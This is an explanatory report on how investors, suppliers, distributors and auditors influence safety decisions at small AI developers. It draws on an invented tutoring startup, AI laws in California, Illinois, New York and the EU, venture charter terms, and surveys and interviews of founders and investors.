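# How investors and commercial partners influence safety decisions at small AI developers

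## Small AI developers and the outside firms they rely on

A small AI developer is a company that builds or adapts AI models and cannot fund its next stage of work from its own revenue or reserves. It relies on others for that money, and usually for computing power and access to customers as well. Headcount is a poor guide to which companies meet this definition. The definition excludes a three-person firm that supports itself on customer revenue, but includes a firm with 200 staff and a well-known model if that firm will soon run out of cash.

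Investors supply small AI developers with money. Computing and model suppliers rent out the processors on which a developer trains and runs its systems, and often provide the underlying model too, since many small developers start from one that a larger company trained. Distributors, such as app stores, model-hosting sites, cloud marketplaces and payment firms, bring in users or collect users' payments. Compliance providers, such as compliance-software firms, auditors, certifiers and evaluators, help a developer meet a standard or attest to others that it does. One company may fill several of these roles, as when a cloud company owns shares in a developer, rents it processors and sells its product.

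Any of these firms may affect a developer's safety decisions. A safety decision is a choice that changes the risk a system poses to others, such as what to test, what to restrict, when to release the system, or whether to withdraw it.

### Rounds, shares, boards and audits

Startups mostly raise money in funding rounds, in which one or more investors pay an agreed sum for newly issued shares. The earliest rounds are usually called "seed" rounds, and later ones Series A, Series B and so on. Each round is meant to fund the company until it can sell shares at a higher price in the next one.

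Equity is ownership in the form of shares. If investors pay $4 million for new shares that make up a fifth of a company, they value the company at $20 million, including their cash. A founder who owned 50% before the investment would then own 40%. Shares normally carry votes and a claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company.

The board of directors is a small group, chosen mainly by shareholders, that appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a budget or a sale of the company. Investors who provide much of the money in a funding round often want a board seat.

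In an audit, an outside examiner checks a company's records or practices against a stated standard and writes a report. Financial auditors examine accounts, while security and AI auditors examine controls, such as who can open customers' data or whether staff ran the tests the company's own policy requires.

Pellam, an invented company, illustrates how a small developer relies on outside firms. It has ten employees and makes a language-tutoring app in which learners chat with fictional characters who answer in text and pictures. Pellam downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) are available to anyone, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on language lessons. It rents processors from one cloud company and sells subscriptions through two app stores. It is also trying to win its first contracts with schools, which want an auditor's report on how it protects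 pupils' data.

Pellam earns $40,000 a month from subscriptions and spends $290,000, a net loss of $250,000. It has $2.25 million in the bank, which will last nine months at that rate. If the founders expect a new funding round to take five months to arrange, they have four months to produce something investors will want to see.

### The main safety decisions

Pellam wants to add a new picture feature to the tutor. Six decisions come up.

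- Pre-release testing: Pellam can pay outside testers to spend six weeks trying to coax sexual or violent pictures out of the characters, or two of its engineers can try for an afternoon.
- Content restrictions: it can train the model to refuse romantic role-play with everyone, or only on accounts that belong to children. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, lists refusal training, output controls, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards against illegal intimate images.
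- Release date: the testers find a failure that will take three months to fix, and the school year starts in one.
- Open or closed weights: if Pellam publishes its fine-tuned weights, it gains attention and free help from outside programmers. Anyone can then strip out the refusals, and Pellam cannot take the file back.
- Incident disclosure: a character encourages a distressed learner to hurt herself. Pellam can tell its users and the schools, or it can patch the fault and keep quiet.
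- Withdrawal: after more such cases Pellam can switch the characters off. The AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in marked-up form, separates withdrawal (stopping further supply of a system) from recall (getting it back, or disabling it, where organisations already use it). For an app that runs on Pellam's own rented servers, one switch does both. For weights that strangers have downloaded, Pellam has no such switch.

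The cautious option usually takes more time or money, and Pellam has little of either. A three-month delay uses up $750,000, a third of its cash, and leaves the founders one month instead of four before they must start raising the next round.

### Yardsticks for smallness

Researchers and legislators have defined small companies quite differently. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American AI startups, who described pressure from investors and clients to oversell their technology. The researchers counted a company as early-stage if it had raised less than $50 million from any source or had not gone beyond a Series B round. They chose early-stage companies because young organisations face many threats to their survival and so depend heavily on others. The funding test is only a proxy for that dependence. Since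 a company has to meet only one of the two criteria, one that raised $300 million in a Series A round qualifies, as does one that raised $5 million, turned a profit and no longer needs outside money.

American frontier-AI laws classify developers by the computing used to train their models and by their revenue. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the template for the others. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and the developer's later modifications. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

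SB 53 places most of its requirements on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers have far fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model (such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions), report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 would therefore not require a startup with little revenue to test for catastrophic risk, even if it had raised a billion dollars and trained a model above the law's compute threshold.

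The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same two thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours for every frontier developer and adds a yearly outside audit for large ones. Large, privately held developers must also give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. The Act does not require this of smaller companies, so it will not reveal their investors' names.

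New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers. An earlier version of the bill also covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a large one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version leaves them out. This omission matters particularly for small companies because distillation is a cheap way for them to get some of a large model's abilities.

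Pellam is far below all of these thresholds. If its fine-tuning took 10²¹ operations, that is a hundred-thousandth of the computing threshold. Its yearly revenue of $480,000 is about a thousandth of the revenue threshold. California's definition is based on the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, even if it started from someone else's frontier-scale model. Illinois's wording is less explicit on this point, so a small firm that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model might want a lawyer's opinion.

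The affiliate rule covers any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. If a technology giant buys control of a small company that has trained a frontier model, the giant's revenue counts and the heavier duties apply. Its revenue does not count if it buys a minority stake without control, however much the developer depends on it in practice.

California's legislators deliberately left small companies out of SB 53. They wrote in the bill's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and called for further legislation. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, so the set of companies it covers may change.

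### The European approach

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum size for providers. Osborne Clarke's text defines a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, for payment or free. A provider's obligations depend mainly on what the model can do and what people use the system for.

Small companies can reach the European threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it at roughly 10²³ training operations for models that generate language, images or video, which is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a thousandth of the American figure. Providers of models above the threshold must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free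 and open-source licence, without monetising it, can be exempt from the documentation requirement but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Duties to assess and reduce risk start at a higher threshold, with models classed as having "systemic risk". Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the law, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a small developer that stays below the threshold may still have these duties.

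Companies that adapt other people's models mostly avoid these obligations. The Commission treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and even then the fine-tuner need only document its own changes. If Pellam's base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴, and Pellam has used one two-thousandth of that. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the original figure is unknown and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵. The Commission's guidelines state its own reading of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a different one.

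Small firms get some regulatory relief in Europe, mostly in paperwork. Article 63 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets small and medium-sized firms simplify parts of the quality management system required for high-risk uses. They must still meet the Act's other requirements, including risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises are not eligible, so a startup can lose the concession if another company holds a large enough stake in it. The 2026 amendments extended several such concessions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), a bulletin from ACT, a trade association that had lobbied for the change.

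Small providers of general-purpose models don't get a lower maximum fine. Article 101 in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for any company with less than €500 million in turnover. A fine that large would bankrupt most startups, though the Commission has to keep the actual fine proportionate.

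### Where contracts take over

None of the three American frontier laws requires Pellam to test its characters, report the conversation with the distressed learner or switch anything off, but its contracts may. The base model's licence may forbid certain uses, an app store may require filters, and a school may require notice of any incident within three days. Where safety laws do not apply to a small developer, contract terms like these may be its only binding safety requirements.

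Lawyers expect such terms to become more common. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois law will change vendor contracts and how buyers vet suppliers, though it binds only a few very large developers. A legal briefing on Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has had an AI audit, even though California does not require one. The prediction and the advice come from firms that sell legal services and are not evidence of what buyers and investors actually do.

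A contract is also weaker than a statute in some respects. The other party can waive a term or never check whether the developer complies with it. A pupil who comes to harm usually cannot enforce the school's contract with Pellam, and the public will probably never read it. The terms also tend to reflect the other party's fears. A payment firm worried about its reputation, for example, may care a great deal about sexual images and hardly at all about bad advice to a distressed teenager.

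There are exceptions, and some of them would catch Pellam:

- The 2026 European Union regulation adds a ban on marketing systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems intended for the purpose. It also covers any system where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A ten-person company with a picture feature has to meet that standard like everyone else.
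- High-risk uses bring duties under the AI Act at any size. ACT names recruitment, education and credit scoring as examples. If Pellam's tutor began to grade pupils for a European school, it could fall into this class. Most small firms will not. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, in its *AI Act* test for small firms, cites a Commission assessment of the 2021 draft that reached that conclusion, because the draft placed obligations only on high-risk applications.
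- California already requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. The summary of that duty on CalMatters, a Californian news site, mentions no revenue or computing threshold.
- Some American states have turned to particular uses instead of particular models. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. A tutor whose characters make friends with the learner may be nearer to a companion chatbot than its founders would like.

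Privacy, consumer protection and negligence laws also apply, mostly regardless of a company's size, but much of this law is invoked only after someone has complained or been harmed. Together, these rules cover certain images, certain uses and some paperwork. They leave Pellam's founders and its contracts to determine when it releases its model, what it does with the weights and how it does most of its testing.

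## What counts as influence, and what surveys and interviews show of it

An outsider has influence over a safety decision if the developer would have decided differently without that outsider's demands, terms or expected reaction. This is a counterfactual test. Suppose Pellam's founders plan six weeks of outside testing for the picture feature, but an investor wants it out before the school year starts, and the founders cut the testing to an afternoon. The comparison case is the same company with the same cash and the same investor, except that the investor does not care about the launch date. If the founders would then have tested for six weeks, the investor influenced the decision. If they would have cut the testing anyway because they were in a hurry themselves, the investor had no influence, however hard the investor pushed.

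The comparison assumes that Pellam keeps its funding. Pellam might not exist without its investors, so if the comparison also removed their money, every funder would count as influencing every decision. A grant with no conditions may pay for testers Pellam could not otherwise afford. It then changes the decision through Pellam's budget, not through the funder's wishes.

The test gives a wrong answer when two outsiders want the same thing. For example, both of Pellam's app stores may require a filter on sexual images. If one store dropped its rule, Pellam would still install the filter for the other, so neither store would seem to have any influence. The solution is to consider what Pellam would do if neither store had the rule, and to treat the influence as joint.

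### Explanations that resemble influence

Researchers can rarely observe what a company would have done without a particular investor or partner. Their evidence is usually a correlation in which startups with a certain kind of investor or partner behave more carefully than startups without one. Influence would produce this correlation, but so would several other factors.

Careful startups may choose careful partners, or careful partners may choose them, so a link between the two doesn't by itself show influence. A fund that backs only companies with a testing policy will own shares in many companies that test, but it may not have changed any of their decisions. If a company wrote its policy to attract the fund, however, the fund's expected reaction did change a decision, even though nobody at the fund had heard of the company yet.

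Advice is harder to separate from influence. An investor who has watched another picture app fail may tell Pellam's founders which requests to test, and they may add those tests because the information is good. One way to check is to ask whether they would have taken the same advice from a stranger with nothing to offer or withhold. If so, the information, rather than the investor's power, changed their minds. Founders may find this hard to judge when the adviser will soon decide whether to invest again.

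Pellam might also copy its policy from a large company's website. This is imitation, and it can happen without the large company knowing. Or the partnership and the careful behaviour may have a common cause. For example, a privacy law could force Pellam to clean up its records, and the clean records could then make Pellam acceptable to a partner with data to share.

### Unspoken objections and rejected investors

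Pellam's founders may drop the six-week test before any investor has mentioned it, because they expect their main investor to object to the delay. The investor has still influenced the decision, since the founders would have run the test if they had expected no objection. This is true even if the investor would happily have waited. In that case, the investor has changed the decision without wanting to or knowing about it, and could undo the effect by telling the founders that a delay is acceptable.

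Influence of this kind leaves no demand, email or contract clause for a researcher to find, and founders who have grown used to their investors' preferences may sincerely report that nobody pressured them. A count of investors' explicit demands will therefore understate their influence.

Now suppose the founders turn down an investor's money because the investor would press for an early launch, and they run the test as planned. The investor has changed their financing decision but had no influence over their testing decision, which is the same as it would have been with a more patient investor.

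But if refusing the money leaves Pellam able to pay for only two weeks of testing, the answer changes. The founders would have taken the money and run a six-week test if the investor had been content with one. The investor's expected reaction therefore shortened the test by four weeks, even though the investor never owned a share.

Refusals also affect what researchers find later, because the investors who remain are the ones who agreed with the founders. A survey of funded startups will therefore find careful founders with patient investors and hardly any conflict.

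### A survey of AI startups

In *Ethical AI development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) report a survey they ran between January and March 2021. They contacted 3,790 AI startups around the world, most of which they found in Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and 225 (6%) replied. Their calculations use 149 to 160 of these companies, depending on the data each calculation needs. The average company was about four years old and had 36 employees.

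Of the 160 companies, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Bessen and colleagues also asked whether these companies had ever turned down business, dismissed an employee or given up training data because of their principles. More than half had done at least one of these. Some of the rest may have ignored their principles, and others may never have faced a conflict.

The companies that worked with technology firms to get data stood out, as did those with experience of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A company counted as having GDPR experience if it had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply.

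| | Share of all 160 companies | Difference if the company had a data-sharing tie | Difference if it had GDPR experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ethical AI principles | 58% | +23 points | +24 points |
| Turned down business because of them | 23% | +23 points | +8 points (not significant) |
| Dropped training data because of them | 21% | +15 points | +18 points |
| Dismissed an employee because of them | 7% | +10 points | +5 points (not significant) |

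The lower rows partly reflect the first, because a company with no principles cannot act on them. About 40% of the companies with principles had turned down business (37 of 93). The share of companies with principles was 23 points higher among those with data-sharing ties. If that were the only difference, the gap in turning down business would be around nine points (40% of 23). The actual gap is also 23 points, so companies with these ties seem to have acted on their principles more often as well.

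It is less clear that large technology companies were responsible. 45% of the companies answered yes to the question "Do you collaborate with other technology firms to access data?", which does not mention the size of those firms. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) found that 48% of a later, larger sample had a data-sharing relationship, but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Most of the ties were probably with other firms.

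Bessen and colleagues made two statistical adjustments. The first, Heckman's selection method, deals with the 94% of companies that did not reply. They used facts available for companies that answered and for those that did not, such as age and location, to estimate how likely each one was to answer. For each respondent they then calculated

$$\lambda = \frac{\phi(w\gamma)}{\Phi(w\gamma)}$$

*w* is the company's age and location, and *γ* is the weight each has in predicting a reply. *φ* is the height of the normal bell curve at their weighted sum, and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The ratio *λ* is large for companies that were unlikely to answer. Adding it to the main regression allows for the possibility that such companies also differ in their ethics. The method works best if something affects the chance of a reply without affecting a company's ethics principles.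 A Californian address made a reply much less likely, but it may well affect both.

The second adjustment, coarsened exact matching, was meant to make companies with principles comparable to companies without them. The researchers grouped companies by age, size and whether they were American, dropped those with no counterpart, and weighted the rest so that both sides had the same mix. Matching companies with data-sharing ties to companies without such ties would have been a better test of what the ties themselves change.

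The main result stayed at 23 points after both adjustments. The adjustments also don't show whether careful startups and technology firms seek each other out. Bessen and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, and suggest that technology firms may prefer to share data with startups that have principles, to limit their own liability. They also suggest that the firms may teach startups about ethics through their training and marketing programmes, which would be advice. Influence in the counterfactual sense requires that some startups adopted principles to get or keep the data. To establish that, a researcher would at least need to know whether the principles or the data sharing came first, but the survey recorded both at a single moment.

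Privacy law cannot explain much of the link between data-sharing ties and principles by causing both. In the survey, companies with GDPR experience were barely more likely than others to have a data-sharing tie (a correlation of 0.07, which could easily be due to chance).

Company size and staff may also explain some of what looks like partners' influence. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people who work on AI in 43 countries, and those in government or mid-sized companies described stronger ethical frameworks than those in smaller organisations. Bessen and colleagues allowed for size only by separating companies with fewer than 11 employees from the others. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and argue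 that firms adopt them to attract scarce AI scientists, who tend to favour responsible practices. A startup that employs such people may also be a more attractive data partner. If Ahmed and Jia are right, recruits influence these policies, and some of the influence that partners appear to have is actually the recruits'.

Even a clear causal link would be only indirect evidence about safety decisions. A company can publish principles without changing its product. Refusing a customer or dropping a dataset may change the risk to other people, depending on the customer and the data. The ethics questions did not cover how long companies tested, whether they delayed a release, or whether they disclosed an incident. The results also date from early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Bessen and colleagues treated training data as the main thing a startup needed from a technology firm. The results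 may not carry over to startups that now rent a larger company's model, because these startups depend on that company for the model itself.

### How the funding result changed

*Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021) reported that a startup's earlier funding had no apparent relation to whether it had ethics principles. The abstract of the March 2022 paper, which describes the same survey, lists funding after the seed stage from institutional investors (professional funds, such as venture capital firms) among the things that make principles more likely. The difference comes from how the researchers measured funding, and the abstract does not reflect the paper's own tables well.

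In the 2022 paper, whether a company had raised money by the end of 2019 also made no significant difference to whether it had principles. But companies with an institutional investor at Series A or later were 25 points *less* likely to have them, which is the opposite of the result in the abstract.

The positive figure comes from a regression that includes both measures of funding and an interaction term for companies that had both. The estimates are −47 points for early money, −6 for an institutional investor and a further +37 for having both. A company with both kinds of funding was therefore 17 points less likely to have principles than a company with neither. Institutional funding looks favourable only among companies that had raised early money, where those with an institutional investor were about 30 points more likely to have principles than those without one.

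Even this narrower result is weak. The interaction has a standard error of 19 points and meets only the loosest of the paper's three standards of significance. It also rests on few companies. The paper's table gives the share of the sample with an institutional investor as 11%, or about 18 companies, but its text gives 24%, or about 38. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, a conference version published in July 2022, includes the findings on data sharing and privacy law in its abstract but omits the one on funding. The 2021 survey is not good evidence that investors made startups more likely to adopt principles.

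The editions also differ on a smaller point. In the 2021 summary, 30% of startups with principles had dismissed an employee because of them and 9% had turned down business. In the 2022 tables, turning down business is far more common than dismissing an employee. Someone probably swapped two chart labels, since it would be surprising if nearly a third of these very small companies had fired someone over AI ethics.

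Impink describes the later sample, in which 376 of 4,593 companies replied (8%) and 59% of respondents had principles. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start ups and AI ethics*, an Australian law firm's summary of research on this sample, reports that 40% had never sacrificed anything to follow their policy. It also reports a new finding that companies with a policy had raised no more money than companies without one, but companies that had taken several practical steps, such as consulting an expert or seeking more representative data, had raised more. Taking one step made little difference, while taking three or more made a significant difference.

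The researchers' explanation is that investors cannot easily see how good a startup is, so they look for signals. Any company can copy a policy from the internet, so investors learn very little from seeing one, while practical steps cost money and are harder to fake. This would be selection by investors, and would count as influence only if founders took the steps because they expected investors to notice. Startups with more money may also have been able to afford more of these steps, although Impink's finding concerns follow-on funding, which companies raise in later rounds.

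### What founders said about pressure

Interviews can get closer to the counterfactual, because a researcher can ask founders why they did something. The founders Winecoff and Watkins interviewed described investors and clients who judged AI products by a single accuracy figure. One said the figure had to be at least 90%, and that the company could switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if necessary. For example, a model that identifies plants from photographs is right under the top 3 measure if the correct name is among its three best guesses. Allowing it five guesses raises the score without changing the model.

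Another founder had trained his company's model on varied, realistic data so that it would work for more people. This lowered the model's accuracy score and made the company look worse than competitors that had used more uniform data. Two founders recalled investors who dismissed their scientific work as a "science project" or a "high school project".

In the counterfactual sense, outsiders influenced the first founder's choice of figure but, on this account, not the model itself. The second founder kept the realistic data despite losing credibility, so outsiders put pressure on him but did not influence that decision. Winecoff and Watkins found more generally that founders tended to change what they told outsiders but did not necessarily change how they worked. A misleading figure can still do harm. For example, a school that buys an AI tutor because of its "95% accuracy" may supervise pupils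 less closely than it should.

To describe these reactions, Winecoff and Watkins used a typology by Christine Oliver, an organisational theorist. It has five responses to outside pressure, running from compliance to resistance. If an investor told Pellam's founders to skip the six-week test, they would be:

- acquiescence, if they skip it
- compromise, if they test for two weeks
- avoidance, if they let the investor think they have skipped it and test anyway
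- defiance, if they openly refuse
- manipulation, if they set out to change what the investor wants, for example by recruiting a respected adviser to argue for testing.

The typology helps separate pressure from influence. The investor changes the decision on testing if the founders acquiesce or compromise. If they avoid or defy the demand, the test goes ahead, and if they respond with manipulation, they are trying to influence the investor. Oliver expected organisations to comply when they gain a lot by it, and to resist when the demand conflicts with their goals, when different outsiders want incompatible things, or when the law compels them. Much of what Winecoff and Watkins heard about was what Oliver calls concealment, a form of avoidance in which an organisation only appears to comply.

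The interviews also showed defiance, mostly over where to get money. Six founders were reluctant to take venture capital. One had worked at a startup that needed to grow slowly, but its investors wanted publicity to raise the next round at a higher valuation. Another worried that investors used to ordinary software would set deadlines too short for sound AI development, which needs expensive data and continual monitoring. Some of the reluctant founders turned to alternatives such as crowdfunding.

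Others took investors' money but chose the investors carefully. One broke off talks because an investor had different plans for selling the company. Another, which had already refused requests from clients, sought investors who would accept losing some sales to keep to the company's values. A researcher who later compared this second company with its investors would find that they agreed, but the agreement would come at least partly from how the company selected them.

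Not every founder can choose investors by their values. One told Winecoff and Watkins that being able to decline money was a luxury. They point out that Black, Latino and female founders raise less money than others and so have fewer chances to choose. Investors could have the most influence over startups with few alternatives, and choosing investors by their values is least likely to protect those startups.

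This evidence should be read with caution. Winecoff and Watkins recruited people through online posts, direct messages and their own contacts, and did not intend the sample to represent AI startups in general. They interviewed only people at startups, who have an obvious motive to present themselves as principled and investors as ignorant. A founder who had weakened a product to please an investor might not tell an interviewer. The interviews, like the 2021 survey, predate ChatGPT. They dealt mainly with how founders define, build and market AI, and contain little about when to release a system or what to do after it has harmed someone.

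### What investors check

In more recent surveys, investors have answered questions about due diligence, the checks they make on a company before buying shares. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) describes a survey of 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026, along with interviews with 30 venture investors and backers of their funds. Reframe Venture, which works with venture funds on responsible investment, ran the survey with two partner organisations. Of the investors surveyed, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible practices in AI and data were more likely to succeed financially.

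Far fewer were equipped to judge those practices. The survey's research lead reports in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that 14%, or about eight people, rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as good. Only 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise, while 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general. According to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026), fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence.

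The true figures may be lower still, because Reframe Venture (2025) invited investors to take part through its own newsletter, whose readers are presumably more interested in the subject than most investors. It had 50 replies at that point and was hoping for 100. Reframe Venture offers a due diligence tool and training in responsible AI, so it has some interest in finding that investors need help. That interest gives it no reason to exaggerate how many already make these checks.

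If investors seldom ask about safety, they probably seldom demand more of it. An investor who has never asked how Pellam tests its characters is unlikely to insist on six weeks of testing. But investors can press for speed without knowing about the testing, because they need no expertise in AI to ask why a product is late. This difference is inferred from the survey and is not one of its findings. A founder who wrongly expects investors to care about safety might still test more because of that expectation.

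Venture funds raise money from limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments, which may also put pressure on startups indirectly. About half of the 56 investors expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes an earlier study of American and European limited partners, in which 75% saw harm from data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk.

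Concern among limited partners does not necessarily lead to close checks. Pandian and Dunbar, writing for Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, cite a PitchBook survey of 418 limited partners in private markets. More than half evaluated how fund managers handle environmental, social and governance risks, but Pandian and Dunbar suspected that most such checks on venture funds were superficial. For a limited partner's concern to change what Pellam does, the fund would have to take it seriously enough to question the founders, and the founders would have to change their decisions in response. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* lists topics for the 2025–26 survey that include how investors assess a startup's data, governance and reliance on other companies' models, but not whether any startup changed its plans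 as a result.

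## Investors' formal rights and their attitude to risk

An investor has formal control over a decision if the law or a contract lets the investor make or block it. These rights mostly come with the shares. Founders and staff usually hold common stock. Investors buy preferred stock, which carries extra powers and the right to collect a fixed sum before the common shareholders are paid if someone buys the company.

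American startups take most of the wording of their charters, which set out what each class of shares can do, from a template published by the US National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, cites a finding that 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 followed it. The template leaves many numbers blank and many clauses optional, and a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024), notes that terms vary a lot with the stage of the company and the investor. The charter terms described here come from the September 2023 edition, which NVCA revised in October 2025.

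### How a board changes hands

Under NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, preferred shareholders elect some of the directors, common shareholders elect others, and all shareholders vote together on the rest. Only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause, so founders cannot dismiss an investor's director for repeatedly questioning product delays.

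Control usually passes from founders to investors in steps. According to Weiss, a fund that leads a large round generally gets a board seat, either a new one or one that a founder or an earlier investor gives up. Suppose Pellam has two founders who own all of it at the start, and in each round investors buy new shares that make up a fifth of the company. Leaving aside shares for staff, the board might change like this:

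| Stage | Founders' directors | Investors' directors | Tie-breaking director | Founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any investment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Seed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Series A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 64% |
| Series B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 51% |

At Series B, one founder gives up a board seat to the new lead investor. Investors then have three of the five seats, although the founders still hold a narrow majority of the shareholder votes.

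At Series A, control of the board depends largely on who picks the tie-breaking director. If all shareholders vote, the founders' 64% lets them choose the director and effectively control the board. If the founders and investors must agree, either side can reject a candidate. Weiss notes that tie-breaking directors stay only as long as both sides approve of them, and that some scholars suspect them of siding with venture funds in the hope of future appointments. Their job is to settle disputes among shareholders, and nobody appoints them to represent Pellam's pupils.

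A company in trouble can lose its board much faster. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that when a startup fails to grow as planned, new investors can insist on a new board under their control and may require earlier investors to swap their preferred stock for common. With nine months of cash left, Pellam could face such terms in its next round.

Fan and Nguyen explain that investors who control a board can use its powers over senior managers and the budget. They could therefore influence the picture feature without holding a vote on it, for example by cutting $80,000 for outside testers or replacing the chief executive with one who promises to launch before the school year.

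Angel Capital Association's *Angel Fundamentals*, a guide for people who invest their own money in young companies, explains that investors often negotiate a list of operational decisions that need board approval, and may give their own director a veto on key matters. If Pellam's list includes budgets and the veto covers them, one investor's director could hold up the testing money even while the founders have a majority.

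Directors, including those an investor chose, owe legal duties to the company and all its shareholders. These duties do not require them to release early. Most startups incorporate under Delaware law. Weiss argues that even a strict reading of that law lets directors put safety first if they can plausibly say that doing so serves the company's long-term value, and that courts rarely second-guess them. A director who tells Pellam's founders that the law forbids a six-week test is therefore probably wrong.

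### Access without a vote

NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), a contract that accompanies the charter, contains an optional clause that lets an investor send a non-voting observer to every board meeting. The observer receives the same papers as the directors. The company can exclude the observer to protect trade secrets or legal advice, or where the investor has a conflict of interest.

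Investors above an agreed shareholding may also visit the company, read its accounts and question its officers. According to Strictly Business Law Blog's *Venture Capital Term Sheet Negotiation* (2014), they typically receive annual and quarterly accounts and a month-by-month budget for the coming year. An investor who reads Pellam's budget will see what a delay costs, but not the results of the company's tests.

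The inspection clause doesn't help much with safety either. The company can hold back whatever it reasonably considers confidential, and it doesn't have to create new material for the investor. If Pellam has never written a risk assessment, an investor cannot use this clause to make it write one. Under the NVCA agreement, smaller investors waive their Delaware law right to inspect the company's books until it goes public, and can ask only for figures on its shares. Someone who bought a small stake in Pellam to monitor its safety would therefore have no right to safety information.

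The agreement also has an optional cybersecurity clause that gives the company 180 days to make reasonable efforts to identify its sensitive data and systems, limit access to them, assess the risks, put safeguards in place and train its staff. At Pellam this would help protect pupils' chat records, but it would not cover what the characters write to pupils.

### What investors can veto

A protective provision lets a class of shareholders veto listed company actions. It gives investors some formal control long before they have a majority of anything. The list in the NVCA charter contains no product launches, tests, incidents or withdrawals, and no budgets either. Several of the items could still decide a safety question:

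| Action that needs investors' consent | Why Pellam's founders might want it |
|---|---|
| Issuing new shares | To raise emergency money during a three-month delay |
| Borrowing above an agreed limit | To cover the same delay with a loan |
| Selling or merging the company | To join an education publisher with an experienced safety team |
| Closing the company down | Because they conclude that they cannot make the characters safe |
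| Changing the charter | To commit the company to a public purpose, or give votes to outside stewards |
| Enlarging the staff share plan (optional) | To recruit a safety engineer they cannot afford to pay in cash |

The veto over new shares is probably the most important for a small developer. Pellam's three-month delay would use up a third of its cash, and the founders might find a new investor to replace that money. Weiss gives the example of existing investors who veto a good offer because they want to lead the round themselves. If that happened at Pellam, the founders might have to release the feature unfixed, even though the investors had never thought about testing. This veto is separate from refusing to invest more of their own money, which any investor can do without a clause.

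Investors can use a veto to block a decision, which can leave Pellam without enough money to delay a release. They can't use it to order a release, whereas a board majority can replace the people who refuse to release. Investors could also use a veto to protect safety, for instance by blocking a sale to a buyer who plans to remove the restrictions on children's accounts.

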